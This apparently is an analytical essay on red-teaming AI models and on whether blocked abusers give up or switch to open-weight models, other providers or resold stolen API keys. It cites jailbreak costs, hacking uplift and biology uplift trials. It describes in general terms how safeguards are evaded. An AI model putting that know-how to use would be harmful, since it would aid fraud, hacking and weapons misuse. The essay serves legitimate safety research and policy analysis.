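One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Managers of the weather product at first liked the testers' invented disaster reports, which they thought could attract attention on social media. As the attacks continued, the managers became furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not repair it.

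Outside rules didn't always help. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

Many testers had little power inside their organisations. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who had to look at violent or pornographic output. At one company, men who found the work on pornography distressing moved to other tasks or left, and managers gradually gave that work to women. Organisations also lose experience when testers leave.

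These accounts come from a small group in one country, and more than half the participants had less than a year's experience. They show that such pressure exists, but not how common it is. Feffer and Sinha describe a similar conflict of interest elsewhere. An internal team may never recommend stopping a release, while an outside team may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. All six exercises they studied found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led the developer to decide against release. Releasing the product may still have been reasonable, because a developer can often reduce a risk without abandoning the product.

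Developers also usually decide who can test their models. Anthropic skipped the UK AI Security Institute's tests for the first time when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

### How many faults developers fix

No large developer appears to publish how many faults its red teams found, how many it fixed and how many it knowingly left in place. Individual cases, such as the repairs to ChatGPT Agent and Claude Fable 5, are encouraging. But companies have more reason to publicise a quick repair than a fault they left alone, so these cases can't be used to estimate the share of faults that get fixed.

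The UK government says its institute's findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. It also points to a roughly 40-fold increase in the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. Fixes based on the findings could explain this increase, but companies may have made many of the same improvements without the institute's help.

Even a complete list of repairs would leave out the faults that nobody had found. Two teams that test the same system independently can estimate the total from the overlap between their findings:

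total faults ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

*n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of faults each team found, and *m* is the number both found. If one team finds 40 faults and the other 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together they have found 58, so fixing all of those would still leave about 42. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easiest faults, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

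### The case for red-teaming

In every exercise that Feffer and Sinha studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A person can notice an odd answer and follow it up with questions that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. Microsoft's testers could not have found the outdated component in the video application with a standard list of harmful prompts.

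Red-teaming also did not begin as a way to certify safety. By the 1960s the US military used the term for teams that imitated the Soviet Union. Feffer and Sinha cite security researchers who warned in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about known weaknesses. A developer who expects to pass or fail also has a reason to choose lenient testers.

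Feffer and Sinha want red-teaming to continue alongside other tests, with clearer aims and fuller reports. They object mainly to people offering it as an answer to every risk. The evidence supports that objection, because a clean result depends so much on who tested, for how long and what they looked for. Equally good evidence shows that red teams find real faults and that developers fix at least some of them.

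No study appears to have measured whether this leads to fewer incidents after release. Comparing companies would not settle the question, because those that test the most may also have better classifiers, more users and more staff looking for incidents. A developer could learn more by taking a set of similar, fairly common harms, choosing half of them at random for extra weeks of red-teaming, and counting confirmed incidents of each kind after release. This could work for faults such as bad legal advice. For help with weapons, leaving half of the risks with less testing would be hard to justify, and incidents may be so rare that neither half would have any.

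## Do people who are blocked give up or go elsewhere?

Even if a developer fixed every fault its red team found and refused nearly every scammer, the number of scams might not fall. It falls only if the scammers depended on that company's model and don't replace it. Criminologists call it displacement when people switch to another target or method, and deterrence when they give up or never try.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose 60% of some kind of abuse runs through guarded services, the safeguards block 90% of that, and 30% of the people they block give up the abuse altogether. Then

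share prevented = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.16

Out of 1,000 attempts, 400 never involve a service with safeguards, 60 get past the safeguards, 378 are blocked and continue elsewhere, and 162 are blocked and abandoned. Raising the block rate from 90% to 99% would prevent only 16 more attempts, while doubling the share of people who give up after a block would prevent 162 more. Yet nearly all company tests measure the block rate.

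The example leaves out two benefits. Safeguards may discourage some people from ever trying, and people who switch to a worse tool may do less damage. If the 378 displaced attempts did 20% less harm on average, total harm would fall by about 24% instead of 16%.

### Open-weight models as a replacement

Blocked users can escape a provider's controls most completely by running an open-weight model at home, where no provider can check their requests or close their account. How much capability an abuser loses by switching depends on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

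Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores closed models already had. For hacking, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a specialised version of Epoch's index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models narrow hacking tasks and longer attacks to carry out on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

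| Comparison | Source | Best open-weight model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Varied | 4 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Hacking, July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking by 6–10 months for most of 2025. That gap has broadly held since July, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges.

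How much an abuser loses by switching to a less advanced model depends on the task as well as on how many months behind that model is. A model from last spring is good enough to write a phishing email, but it may fail against a well-defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Safeguards on closed models are most useful just after a jump in capability like this, when no open-weight model can do the same.

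That advantage is temporary, and AISI treats the gap as advance notice of when an ability will be available without a closed developer's protections. A classifier on the best closed model therefore limits misuse of a new hacking ability for perhaps half a year, time defenders can use to fix the weaknesses the model can find.

Safeguards trained into an open-weight model add little to this delay, because people can remove them. Some models lack them to begin with. When the British and American institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, it helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, according to The Decoder. Its weaker ability was a bigger obstacle to attackers than its safeguards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the newest closed models.

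Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so some attackers will choose one even if nobody has blocked them. In the invented example, this would lower the share of abuse that runs through guarded services below 60%, and better classifiers couldn't raise it again.

Restricting the release of weights would also take tools away from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster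 than a hospital can.

### Less guarded services and other people's accounts

A blocked user can also try another company's model. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak at random cost about $58 on Grok 4.5, while the same method found none on Claude Fable 5. Users can also turn to nudification sites for sexual images that the large companies refuse to make.

Providers can't easily tell a blocked user who has moved to a competitor from one who has given up. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says skilled attackers may deliberately choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's reports on hackers probably understate what the most capable ones do. OpenAI only learned that its refusal hadn't stopped the campaign against Sanae Takaichi because the user came back and asked for help with a status report.

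A third route is to buy access from a reseller, who sells the use of API keys that may be stolen or registered under false names. The buyer can then use the best closed models without an account that the provider can trace to them. The activist who attacked European political parties relied on stolen keys for a month. But the buyer's requests still pass through the provider's classifiers, so reselling weakens bans and account monitoring much more than it weakens the blocking of individual requests.

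### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are software, originally designed for red-teaming, that directs AI agents through an attack. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

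The statement is direct evidence that attackers use two of the three routes, but weaker evidence that they switched to them after being blocked, because the NCSC didn't say how many attackers used each route or whether a service with safeguards had refused them first.

It is also unclear how much total harm has risen. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still reported no matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws. Both statements are compatible with the later one if AI-assisted attacks grew from a small base, or if attackers used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out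 by hand. A count of AI-assisted attacks can therefore overstate the number of additional attacks.

### What access to a model adds

Someone who can't get help from any model may still go ahead without it. Safeguards can then prevent only the harm that depended on the AI's help.

In hacking, that help seems to be mainly speed and volume. The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, but that attackers were still exploiting known kinds of weakness. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

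The best experimental evidence on biological weapons comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

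| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the AI group got at least as far as the other group at nearly every intermediate step. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

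The estimate also gives a rough limit on what safeguards could have prevented. If AI multiplies the chance of success by *u*, a perfect block would prevent a share of 1 − 1/*u* of the successes among people who keep trying and find no replacement. That share is about 30% when *u* is 1.42 and about 62% when it is 2.62.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also well over a year old, and newer ones would probably help more.

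In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials, and only 29 went on to use both the right materials and the right method. The success rate among those 29 was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. Better advice doesn't prove that novices would succeed in the laboratory, but it removes one of the reasons they failed.

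SecureBio biologists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. If they are right, controlling access to good advice matters more than the 2025 trial suggests.

AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. These were mid-2025 models too, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Developers have strengthened their protections since then, so that figure is a poor guide to today's best-defended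 systems.

### Whom delay and cost deter

Supporters of safeguards can argue that most abusers are casual and that a small obstacle stops many of them. Nudification sites existed long before Grok's image feature, yet Grok's users made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days once the tool was in an app they already used. Many of those users had probably never looked for a specialised site, so blocking them in the app may be enough to stop them.

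A worse substitute can also make a difficult project fail. The novices in the 2025 trial often couldn't tell that a model had given them bad advice. Someone who moves from the best closed model to a weaker one may have the same problem, at least until the weaker one improves. Delay helps more with such projects than with fraud, because police could stop a long project, or the person could change their mind, before anyone is hurt.

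The opposing argument is that safeguards stop only the careless, because an abuser has to find a replacement only once and can then use it many times. If a scammer spends $58 on finding a jailbreak and uses it for 10,000 messages, the jailbreak adds about half a cent to the cost of each. One skilled person can also package a tool that others can use with far less skill, as with the hacking frameworks.

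Lawfare takes this view of limits on closed models in cybersecurity, arguing that "the genie is out of the bottle". Its example is Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model that performed competitively on structured hacking tasks within about two months of the closed models it was compared with. But Kimi was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the tasks where a better model would most help a well-funded attacker.

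The evidence so far suggests that whether blocked people give up or go elsewhere depends on the kind of abuse. Small obstacles probably prevent a good deal of impulsive abuse, such as making a fake nude from a classmate's photograph. They probably do much less to stop professional fraud and hacking, where people repeat the same work and have money to gain. For weapons, a few months' delay could matter a great deal, but there are too few cases to show whether it has.

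### How to measure the harm prevented

Several events, including X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026, could serve as natural experiments, in which a safeguard appears or disappears for reasons unrelated to the study. The best-known estimate of Grok's sexualised images ends on 9 January, the day X first limited the feature. Researchers could repeat the count for the following weeks to measure how much abuse ended on X, and use visits to nudification sites over the same period to help estimate how much moved elsewhere.

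When Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June, nobody could use it for 19 days. The suspension would be a poor test of whether blocked people give up or go elsewhere, because the model had been public for only three days and few abusers can have come to depend on it. The EU's ban on nudification services is more promising. Researchers could compare the number of victims in EU countries and in similar countries outside the EU, before and after 2 December. If the number fell in both groups, the ban probably wouldn't be the cause.

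A convincing study would need to count victims or losses using data that doesn't depend on the provider's own detection, such as records from hospitals, banks or helplines. It would also need to follow the same harm across other services, so that displaced abuse isn't mistaken for prevented abuse. For fraud, a provider could introduce a stronger classifier in some countries before others, in random order, and compare reported losses.

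The effect would also be detectable only if there were enough cases. If 400 people a month were victims and a safeguard prevented 16% of cases, the count would fall by 64. Monthly counts that high typically differ by about 27 through chance alone, so the fall would probably stand out. With 10 victims a month, the count would fall by less than two, while chance differences would be about four.

Attacks with biological weapons are far too rare for this method, so researchers have to measure whether people can complete harmless stand-in tasks. They could repeat the 2025 trial with current models and four groups: internet only, an unguarded closed model, the same model with its safeguards on, and an open-weight model. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the safeguards reduce completion, and the fourth would show how much of that reduction an abuser could undo by switching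 to an open-weight model. The trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.
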